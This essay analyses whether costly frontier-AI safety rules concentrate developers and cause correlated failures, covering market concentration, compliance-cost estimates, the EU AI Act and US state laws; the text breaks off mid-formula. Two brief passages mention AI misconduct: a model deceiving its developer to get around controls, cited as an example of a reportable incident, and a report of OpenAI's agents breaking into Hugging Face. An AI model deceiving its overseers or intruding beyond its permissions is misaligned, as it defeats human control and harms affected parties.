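# Does costly AI regulation leave a few developers whose systems fail in the same way?

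## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have begun to write safety rules for them. These rules may require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report accidents or admit outside auditors. Critics argue that the cost of compliance drives out smaller developers and leaves only a few firms, which have the same data, methods and blind spots, so one flaw could make all their systems fail at once.

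The strongest form of the claim is that a safety rule costs roughly the same to obey whatever a firm's size, so large firms can afford it while small ones close or never start. On this account, the survivors hire from the same pool of people, train on much the same text and pass the same tests, so their models have the same weak points. The rule therefore replaces many small accidents with one large one, in which an attacker finds a shared weak point and the hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on the models all fail together, with no differently built system to switch to.

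Few advocates make every part of this claim. The economic argument comes from *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The argument is about fixed costs, which stay about the same whatever the size of the firm. A compliance bill of $2 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion a year, but 20 percent for a startup that takes in $10 million. Another R Street piece explains why large AI companies might welcome such costs. Sincere safety advocates supply the moral case for a rule, and established firms profit because it raises their rivals' costs. Neither piece discusses shared failure. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, comes closer. It compares frontier AI with the American car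 industry under Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, when buyers had little choice and the cars resembled one another.

The clearest source for the step from few firms to shared failure is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. When many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit a weakness in it across all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor have a narrower target than R Street, and their argument is not one against AI regulation in general. They oppose what they call nonproliferation: licences to build powerful AI, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They support transparency requirements and incident reporting, and they reject the idea that regulation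 and innovation trade off against each other. Their later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, places voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

Both halves of the claim sometimes appear together. At the expert roundtable recorded in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), several participants feared that AI rules would deepen market concentration, and participants also feared that a concentrated market would depend on too few suppliers. Corrigan argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that competition would keep American AI from becoming a "digital monoculture".

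Opponents of the claim also disagree with each other. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that well-drafted safety laws leave nearly all startups unaffected. Other writers accept that rules burden small firms but think the price of computing determines how many developers there are, and some doubt that similarity between AI systems does as much harm as critics suppose.

### Concentration, monoculture and correlated failure

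Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so five firms with 20 percent each score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Two firms with 50 percent each score 2 × 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. In an example from the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent score 2,600, whereas four equal firms would score 2,500. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to The Fashion Law's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which cites the 2023 merger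 guidelines. Five AI developers with equal market shares would be above that threshold before any safety rule took effect.

Divided by 10,000, the index also gives the probability that two randomly chosen units of sales come from the same supplier. With five equal firms that probability is one in five, and with two it is one in two. Concentration alone therefore makes some failures shared, even if no two developers' models have anything in common.

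Monoculture here means that many decisions rest on the same system, or on systems so similar that they fail in the same way. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop means that one pest can destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use it for the case in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) defines it more broadly to include similar datasets and similar models. The claim about regulation needs the broader definition because rival developers do not sell identical models.

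Market concentration and monoculture can occur separately. Suppose twenty companies sell software that screens job applications, each with 5 percent of sales. Their HHI is only 500, but if all twenty built their products on one developer's model, the market is still a monoculture. Two developers with equal sales would have an HHI of 5,000, yet if they shared no data, staff or methods, their systems might have quite different weaknesses.

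Correlated failure means that separate systems fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose two models each give a wrong answer in 1 percent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000. If testers find both wrong in 50 cases out of 10,000, the errors are strongly correlated. At 100 out of 10,000, the two models fail on exactly the same cases, so neither can catch the other's errors. Each model's error rate is 1 percent in all three scenarios, and only the overlap between their errors changes. Correlated failures often have a common cause, which is a single flaw or event that makes several systems fail at once.

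### The four links

With these terms in hand, the claim comes apart into four statements:

1. Rules impose costs that weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
2. Those costs, and not something else, remove developers or deter new ones from entering.
3. Fewer developers means more similar systems.
4. Similar systems fail together, at a cost greater than what better oversight of a few developers saves.

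The claim holds only if all four statements are true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each statement a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴).

There is less disagreement than the debate suggests about whether compliance costs fall unequally. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, grants that any fine or compliance burden hurts startups more than incumbents, but argues that a law can exempt startups. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, and New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in June 2025, covered only companies that spend more than $100 million on training. For a company at that threshold, R Street's illustrative $2 million would be 2 percent of the training budget. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z),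 which invests in AI startups and so has a stake in the answer, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that limits based on a model's cost or power often fail to spare small companies. It proposes limits based on revenue instead. This link in the argument would fail if the rules in force exempted small developers in practice, or if compliance took a trivial share of what the smallest covered developer spends.

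Regulation can burden developers without changing how many of them compete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, attributes concentration to the up-front cost of building a leading model, which by then could reach hundreds of millions of dollars for computing power, skilled staff and data. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own uses, inherently tend towards concentration. Frazier partly agrees, saying that the industry will tend to concentrate as long as progress depends on scale. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) instead blame a lack of regulation, arguing that AI now rests on concentration because Congress failed to regulate the surrounding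 markets, including cloud computing, search engines and app stores.

This part of the claim fails if there would be just as few developers without the rules. That is hard to observe directly because companies that never started leave no record, so researchers have to compare periods or places with and without a rule, as they have done for banking and web technology. The R Street Institute cites research in which five or six companies have traded the lead in AI, with about ten more close behind. If those followers dropped out after a costly rule took effect, while similar firms not subject to it carried on, that would be the kind of evidence the claim needs.

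The claim also requires that having fewer developers makes their systems more alike, which advocates tend to assume. When developers leave, each remaining model gains market share, so its flaws reach more people. Narayanan and Kapoor's Windows example needs only this effect, which doesn't necessarily make the remaining models more similar. Frazier's three carmakers may have built similar cars because there were only three of them, or because they sold to the same drivers. AI developers use overlapping data, and many organisations publish their code and training methods in full. These practices could make fifty developers' models nearly as alike as five developers' models, in which case losing a developer would reduce variety only slightly. Measuring how much different models' errors overlap can test this. The claim fails at this step if the overlap is about as large with many developers as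 with few, or if the firms that leave had only been adapting the leaders' models.

Judging whether shared failures do more harm than oversight prevents requires evidence about both. On the harm from shared failures, the *International AI Safety Report* warns that problems in one widely used model could affect finance, healthcare and other critical sectors at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that harm can also arise without a sudden shock. When decision-makers converge on one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

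Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which mainly uses the example of hiring. If every employer uses the same ranking, the runner-up for one job is the best remaining candidate for the next. The number of people left without work is the same as under varied rankings, because the number of jobs is the same. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect when every outcome traces back to one algorithm. They concede that a varied set of algorithms pools more information, unless someone can combine them all into one. The argument about the number of people without work depends on a fixed supply of jobs. It does not carry over to a payment system, where the number of breakdowns is not fixed, though the point about detection might.

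The case for oversight is that governments can watch the companies that control powerful AI if there are only a handful of them. Frazier admits that more laboratories at the frontier may make loss of control or the theft of a model more likely, but replies that these harms are only possible, while a closed market guarantees stagnation. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, favours many competing models that check one another, but would change his mind if he believed that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. If one careless developer can cause a disaster alone, each additional developer adds to the risk, but variety limits the damage when the danger comes from many systems failing together. The link between fewer developers and greater damage fails if supervisors of a small field find and repair enough flaws to outweigh the wider reach of the ones they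 miss.

### Sameness without exit

Rules could also make AI systems alike without driving anyone out. If five developers each hold 20 percent of the market before and after a law takes effect, the HHI stays at 2,000. But if the law holds all five to the same tests, each will adjust its training until its models pass, and a weakness that the tests miss can survive in all five. Frazier writes that regulation may also "lock in" particular architectures, training procedures and evaluation methods. Citing the economist W. Kip Viscusi, Frazier observes that courts and regulators tend to judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones. A developer who fears legal trouble will therefore keep to established methods, even where an untried one might be safer.

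Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, offers a precedent in the company's essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026). In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three credit-rating agencies because it needed their ratings for its capital rules, but it published no criteria by which another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they went on to give their top rating to securities built on subprime mortgages. Gomez competes with the larger AI companies whose proposals the essay attacks, and the essay simplifies the history. The regulator's barrier did keep the number of agencies small, but the agencies were also all paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. Ten agencies paid in that way might have made the same mistake.

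Researchers can test whether rules drive developers out by counting firms and finding out why some left. Testing whether rules make developers more alike requires measuring their similarity before and after a common standard arrives, while holding the number of firms constant. Bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis, allow such a comparison. Proof that no AI developer had ever closed because of a safety rule would refute the argument about exit but not the one about convergence. Refuting the convergence argument would require showing that developers under common tests still differ as much as before, or that the tests remove more shared flaws than they leave behind.

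The remedies also differ. An exemption for small firms protects them from costs they cannot afford, but it does not stop five large developers from training towards the same test. To counter convergence, lawmakers can vary the tests or let developers choose their own methods. Salib notes that SB-1047 and the RAISE Act have each company write its own plan and act reasonably, without prescribing a particular safeguard. The R Street Institute likewise prefers clear liability standards to mandatory monitoring systems and compliance staff, partly because such mandates tend to lock in today's technology. Frazier, however, lists vague liability standards among the things that push developers back to familiar methods. A flexible rule may therefore discourage variety if developers cannot tell what it requires.

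## Whom do today's AI rules bind, and what does compliance cost?

A rule can drive out only the companies that it covers or that expect it to cover them soon. As of December 2026, binding safety rules for frontier developers come from the European Union and three American states, and six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. Most of the binding rules apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers measure that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs.

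### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies at lower levels of training compute than the American laws. Its rules for general-purpose models start at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers (companies that put a model on the market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Stricter duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Act presumes a "systemic risk". Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of these models must also take measures against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF),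 a Washington think tank, counts 12 developers that have probably crossed the higher threshold, seven of them American and one European.

A provider can meet these duties by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, or by showing in some other way that it complies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of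 models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, education or policing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was under negotiation, notes that the delay does not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

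The two sets of rules apply to different companies. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model may face the high-risk rules, but it seldom becomes a model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only if the firm's modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the high-risk rules drove such a firm out of the market, buyers would have fewer hiring tools to choose from, but the number of frontier developers would stay the same.

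### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the higher of the EU's two thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right place to start.

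The laws have two tiers. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must do more. It must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) concludes that only a few companies may qualify at present, though the number could rise quickly by 2030. The main differences between the laws are these:

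| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
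| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Developers pay the state's administrative costs | No | No | Yes |

New York's governor negotiated amendments to the state's law that dropped the $100 million training-cost test and brought the law close to California's. KPMG follows the amended text, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists the test. New York's legislators had also passed an audit requirement, which was removed after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement despite strong lobbying by technology companies. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that lobbying, which fits the R Street Institute's suspicion that established firms welcome costs their rivals will also have to pay, but fits equally well with the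 two companies wanting audits for safety's sake.

The federal government has relied on promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines followed in December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord doesn't bind companies that did not sign, so any compliance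 costs fall on six large firms.

### The Future Society's estimate

In December 2023, as European negotiators were settling the AI Act, the AI governance non-profit The Future Society estimated what the Act's rules for AI models would cost developers. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It counted only tasks that the law would add to what developers were already doing, and found three such tasks.

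The estimate for internal testing assumes five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries: three operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year each, and two researchers at about €425,000 each. That comes to roughly €362,500 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. More capable models need longer tests, so the analysis adds a third to the time for each tenfold increase in computation. It bases the cost of outside testing on interviews and comparable industries. For documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking one's own work, it uses a flat €360,000 from the European Commission's assessment of the Act.

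The Future Society then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model, which it defined as the purchase price of chips and other hardware, a year of staff costs, and electricity costs.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €0.36 million | €0.48 million | €0.64 million |
| Outside testing | €0.10 million | €0.14 million | €0.41 million |
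| Documentation and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.36 million | €0.36 million |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of all spending | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Between the smallest model and the largest, the compliance bill rises by a factor of 1.7 while the investment rises by a factor of 33. The burden is therefore regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share from those who spend less. If *F* is the fixed part of the bill, *v* the part that grows with each euro invested, and *I* the investment, then the bill as a fraction of the investment is

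$$\frac{F + vI}{I} = \frac{F}{I} + v$$

A straight line through the two ends of the table gives a fixed cost *F* of about €0.81 million and a *v* of about 0.03 percent. Nearly all of the small developer's cost is fixed, and *F/I* shrinks as the investment grows. The Future Society's figures therefore support the mechanism that R Street describes, even though The Future Society set out to show that the costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules.

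Still, the amounts are small. Few investors who would put €61 million into a model would withdraw over another €0.82 million. Under the American laws, the full set of duties starts at $500 million in revenue. A company of that size facing the highest cost in the table would spend about 0.3 percent of its revenue, if euros and dollars are treated as roughly equal.

### How far could the estimate be wrong?

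The Future Society based its cost estimates on a draft of the EU's AI Act that differs from the final law. Under the final Act, a developer at 10²⁴ FLOP must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but has none of the systemic-risk duties. It would therefore avoid most of the estimated €0.82 million cost, and the 1.34 percent figure overstates its burden. The smallest developer with systemic-risk duties is now the one at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the estimate is 0.42 percent.

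Other assumptions make the burden look too small. The Future Society based its staff costs on OpenAI's 2022 spending and used the same €41 million for every size of model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about two-thirds of the total investment. A startup that trained the same model with €5 million in staff costs would invest about €24 million, and the same compliance bill would be 3.3 percent of its spending. Cheaper chips also raise compliance's share of spending, because they lower the investment needed to reach a threshold without reducing the paperwork.

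The Future Society's estimate of five extra employees for a few months also seems too low for the duties now in force. Quarterly summaries, yearly reviews of the safety plan and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents require staff all year. Employing the five for twelve months would cost €1.45 million, which would bring the total compliance cost to about 0.8 percent of spending at 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.11 percent at 10²⁶.

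Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, also published by the American Enterprise Institute, examines several. One was for a federal rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, from at most 15 companies. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, but 1,000 each if only five shared the same total. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations replied that 5,000 hours was a serious underestimate. Their members would have had to do the reporting, so they knew the work but also had a reason to exaggerate it.

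Rinehart's own alternative is weaker evidence. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed for the first year of the federal rule. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380, and ChatGPT's was 280, which is below the official figure. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a rough check. His critique has stronger support in a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that 76 of 200 federal paperwork estimates never converted hours into dollars. One estimate had understated the cost by as much as $270 million, and another had overstated the time by more than 12 million hours. Such errors are a reason to distrust a precise figure, but they do not show that the true cost is always higher.

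A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford even the pessimistic estimates of compliance costs. If Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours were right and every hour cost $395, the highest market rate Rinehart quotes for any of the workers involved, compliance would cost about $450,000 a year. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, whom Rinehart cites, put the yearly cost at between $570,000 and $815,500.

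If The Future Society underestimated compliance costs by a factor of ten, compliance would take about 0.7 percent of spending at 10²⁶ FLOP, 4 percent at 10²⁵ and 12 percent at 10²⁴. A burden of 12 percent could well deter a new developer. But at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the American laws begin to apply, the cost would still hardly decide whether a company stays.

These figures come from an advocacy group, government departments, chatbots and an executive whose company does not build frontier models. None comes from a frontier developer's accounts, and none covers the cost of complying with the final EU model rules or the three state laws. In a complaint published in September 2026, Nagrath says that the AI Act means significant compliance costs for American firms but gives no amount. The estimates therefore support only a rough judgement of how large compliance costs are. A developer could improve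 on them by publishing what it spent on the EU's Code of Practice or on SB 53, separately from the testing it would have done anyway.

### Costs outside the estimate

The Future Society left security out of its cost estimate, although the draft it priced required cybersecurity. In its Illinois plan, a company must explain how it protects the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft or tampering. Guarding them against a capable intruder could cost far more than writing the explanation. Only spending beyond what the company would have spent without the law counts as a compliance cost. A developer with billions invested in a model has its own reasons to guard it. A smaller company might have chosen weaker protection, in which case the law would cost it more.

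Overlapping laws also add to compliance costs. American states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Most do not concern frontier models, and those that do have become similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A company that has written a plan for California can reuse most of it in Illinois. Even if it reused nothing and paid The Future Society's full compliance figure four times, once for the EU and once for each of three states, the total would be under 0.3 percent of its spending on a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

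The cost of legal liability is harder to estimate. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. Much of that exposure comes from ordinary law and would exist without any AI statute, but the two can interact. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, plaintiffs in a class action cited California's SB 53 to argue that OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying the AI had acted autonomously.

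The estimate also excludes fines, and the EU's maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for small companies than for large ones. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with €10 million in turnover could in principle be fined one and a half times its turnover.

Nagrath is concerned with the largest companies. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was on course to bring in about $13 billion of that. A fine of 3 percent of total revenue would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the AI revenue. (The 7 percent maximum that Nagrath cites applies to the Act's most serious violations, not to breaches of model providers' duties.) Nagrath complains that the Act burdens large American companies more than their Chinese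 competitors, which sell little in Europe. If that is right, the threat of fines is greatest for large, diversified companies, the same ones that critics of regulation expect to survive.

### Disclosure, audits, licences and impossible duties

How compliance costs vary with company size depends largely on the kind of rule. Disclosure costs the least, and its cost varies least with size, because a small developer's safety plan has to cover much the same subjects as a large one's. Tiers therefore matter most for disclosure rules. The hardware and electricity for a model of 10²³ FLOP, where the AI Act's lightest duties begin, would cost about €1.9 million on The Future Society's assumptions. Technical documentation, which the European Commission estimates at up to €30,000, would add up to 1.6 percent to that. The whole €0.82 million package would add 43 percent.

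Audits cost more and depend on a market that barely exists. In 2023 academics and non-profits did most outside testing, so The Future Society had no real prices and guessed what a mature market would charge. Its estimate for outside testing is four times as high for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP as for one trained with 10²⁴, a hundredth of the computation, so audits too would weigh more on smaller developers. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few people have it, and six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, so early prices may well be high. The Illinois law will add less to those six companies' costs if the same auditors can do the work the state requires.

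Illinois also charges large developers for the state's costs of running the law, through a fee that Levi and colleagues describe as allocated "pro rata". If the state divides the total equally, the smallest covered developer pays as much as the largest, and each developer's share grows whenever another leaves. If the state divides it by revenue, each developer pays the same percentage of its revenue.

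None of the laws described here requires a company to get a licence, which a regulator could refuse, before building a frontier model. Illinois comes closest by forbidding a large developer to build or run one without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mainly identifies the company and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

A true licence, or any review before release, would burden developers mainly by delaying releases. An executive order of June 2026 gives the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before their developers release them to other trusted partners, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports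 that the president put off signing the longer version after the industry objected.

Developers fought over the number of days because delay is expensive. Suppose a developer has put €1.99 billion into a 10²⁶ FLOP model and its capital costs 10 percent a year. If a review keeps the model off the market for 30 days, the idle capital costs about €16 million, more than eleven times The Future Society's figure for total compliance costs. For the €61 million model, the same delay costs about €0.5 million. Both amounts are 0.8 percent of the investment, so a delay of fixed length is expensive but, unlike paperwork, not regressive. The calculation leaves out sales lost to a competitor who releases first. It also assumes that both companies can wait, which may not be true of a startup that needs revenue from its new model to pay next month's salaries.

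The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, would also count the products that never appear because regulation discouraged someone from starting. This is a real cost in principle and could be larger than all the others, but it is also the hardest to measure, so a critic can choose whatever estimate suits the argument.

A small firm cannot meet some duties however much it spends. A.B. 412, a bill proposed in California, would require developers of generative AI to keep records of the copyrighted works in their training data and to answer owners who ask whether their work was used. The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of copyrighted works to check against, and hiring more staff would not change that. Copyright arises when an author writes something down, whether or not it is registered, and text collected from the web often carries no reliable sign of who owns it.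 Even for a registered work, the public record usually gives a title and an owner but no copy that software could compare with the training data.

A startup that adapts an open-weight model is in an even worse position, because the original developer may never have disclosed its training data. A large developer faces the same gaps in the records, but it can buy licences from publishers, settle claims and keep selling while disputes continue. The EU's copyright duties are easier to meet because they require a summary of the training content, and a company that modifies someone else's model has to account only for the data and computation it added, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

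## What besides regulation keeps the number of frontier developers small?

The field was concentrated before any of these rules took effect. At the end of 2023 OpenAI received 39 percent of all spending on generative AI, according to market figures in Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received another 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,470, well above the American threshold of 1,800. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as one supplier, the figure is 4,810. The EU's duties for model providers began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Compliance costs cannot explain concentration that came earlier, unless developers stayed out of the market for fear of rules that legislators were still drafting.

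### Why a few large developers have the advantage

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek first set out the economics in 2023, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, and *Concentrating Intelligence* is their revision. A developer pays for training once: computing power, data, skilled staff and energy. After that, each further customer costs little to serve. If training costs *F*, serving one customer costs *v*, and there are *n* customers, the average cost per customer is

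$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

Suppose training costs $100 million, roughly what OpenAI spent on GPT-4. A developer with a million customers must recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $1 from each. Because of this economy of scale, a newcomer has to grow very large or charge more for the same product.

Developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several products more cheaply than several companies could. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and answer medical questions, so its developer can spread the cost of training, data and research over many markets. Vipra and Korinek conclude that a single producer would be cheapest, since rivals who train similar models pay for the same work twice. They do not recommend this, because a single producer would have too much market power.

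Latecomers also have more trouble getting researchers, data and technical knowledge. Researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for ambitious work, so a new company has to pay more to hire them. Early developers collected text from the web while most of it was open, but by 2024 about 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Google and Meta can still train on material from their own platforms. Developers have become more secretive, which makes their methods harder to copy.

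Most developers also depend on computers rented from cloud companies. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while also building competing models. Google had invested in Anthropic and was its preferred provider. These deals gave OpenAI and Anthropic the means to reach the frontier, but a newcomer without a similar backer may have to rent from a competitor. OpenAI also asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals.

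Vipra and Korinek argue that the market tends to concentrate on its own, and they give this as a reason to regulate the most capable models, somewhat as governments regulate electricity companies. The critics, by contrast, see concentration as a result of regulation.

### Compliance next to the cost of computing

A simple model shows how much each kind of cost matters. Suppose that developers together earn a gross profit *G* each year from selling access to their models, before they pay for training, and that they share it equally. If each must spend *F* a year to stay at the frontier and *c* on compliance, the number that can break even is

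$$N = \frac{G}{F + c}$$

If *G* is €10 billion and *F* is €2 billion, the market supports five developers without compliance costs. This value of *F* is close to The Future Society's figure for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. Compliance costs of €14 million per developer, ten times The Future Society's highest estimate, would reduce *N* to 4.97. The fifth developer would leave only if it was already within about 0.7 percent of breaking even.

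Growth in computing costs has a far larger effect. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for frontier systems has roughly tripled each year. If *F* triples to €6 billion while *G* stays the same, *N* falls below two. The market would have to grow to €30 billion to keep all five developers. Whether their number shrinks therefore depends mostly on whether training costs rise faster than revenue, which Korinek and Vipra say is unclear. The model makes survival look easier for small developers than it is, because it ignores the price cuts that rivals force on one another. In 2024 those cuts were so deep that, by many accounts, the leading companies barely covered the cost of running their models.

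The sums have since become much larger. Leading developers have now committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on computing. A company that released ten models a year for ten years, and paid ten times The Future Society's highest estimate for each, would spend about €1.4 billion on compliance, less than 1 percent of a €200 billion commitment. This comparison somewhat understates the burden of compliance, because the commitments cover computers for serving customers as well as training models, and a newcomer would not have to match them in full. But a newcomer would still have to raise many billions before compliance costs of this size could affect its prospects at the frontier.

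### The case that followers catch up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that these costs do not lead to monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. High training costs create a natural monopoly only if they are large compared with demand, and Goldstein and Salib think they are not. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. A market that size can support several companies that each spend $1 billion.

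That comparison leaves out what OpenAI spends on research, failed experiments and staff. Like training costs, these costs do not depend on how many customers it has. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth. But if a company must keep making that investment to stay at the frontier, that spending belongs in *F*.

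Goldstein and Salib's better argument concerns companies just behind the frontier. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a much stronger model, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure omits the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price.

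They give two reasons to expect more of this. Better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability about every eight months, by one estimate. And capability rises slowly with computation, following a power law:

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

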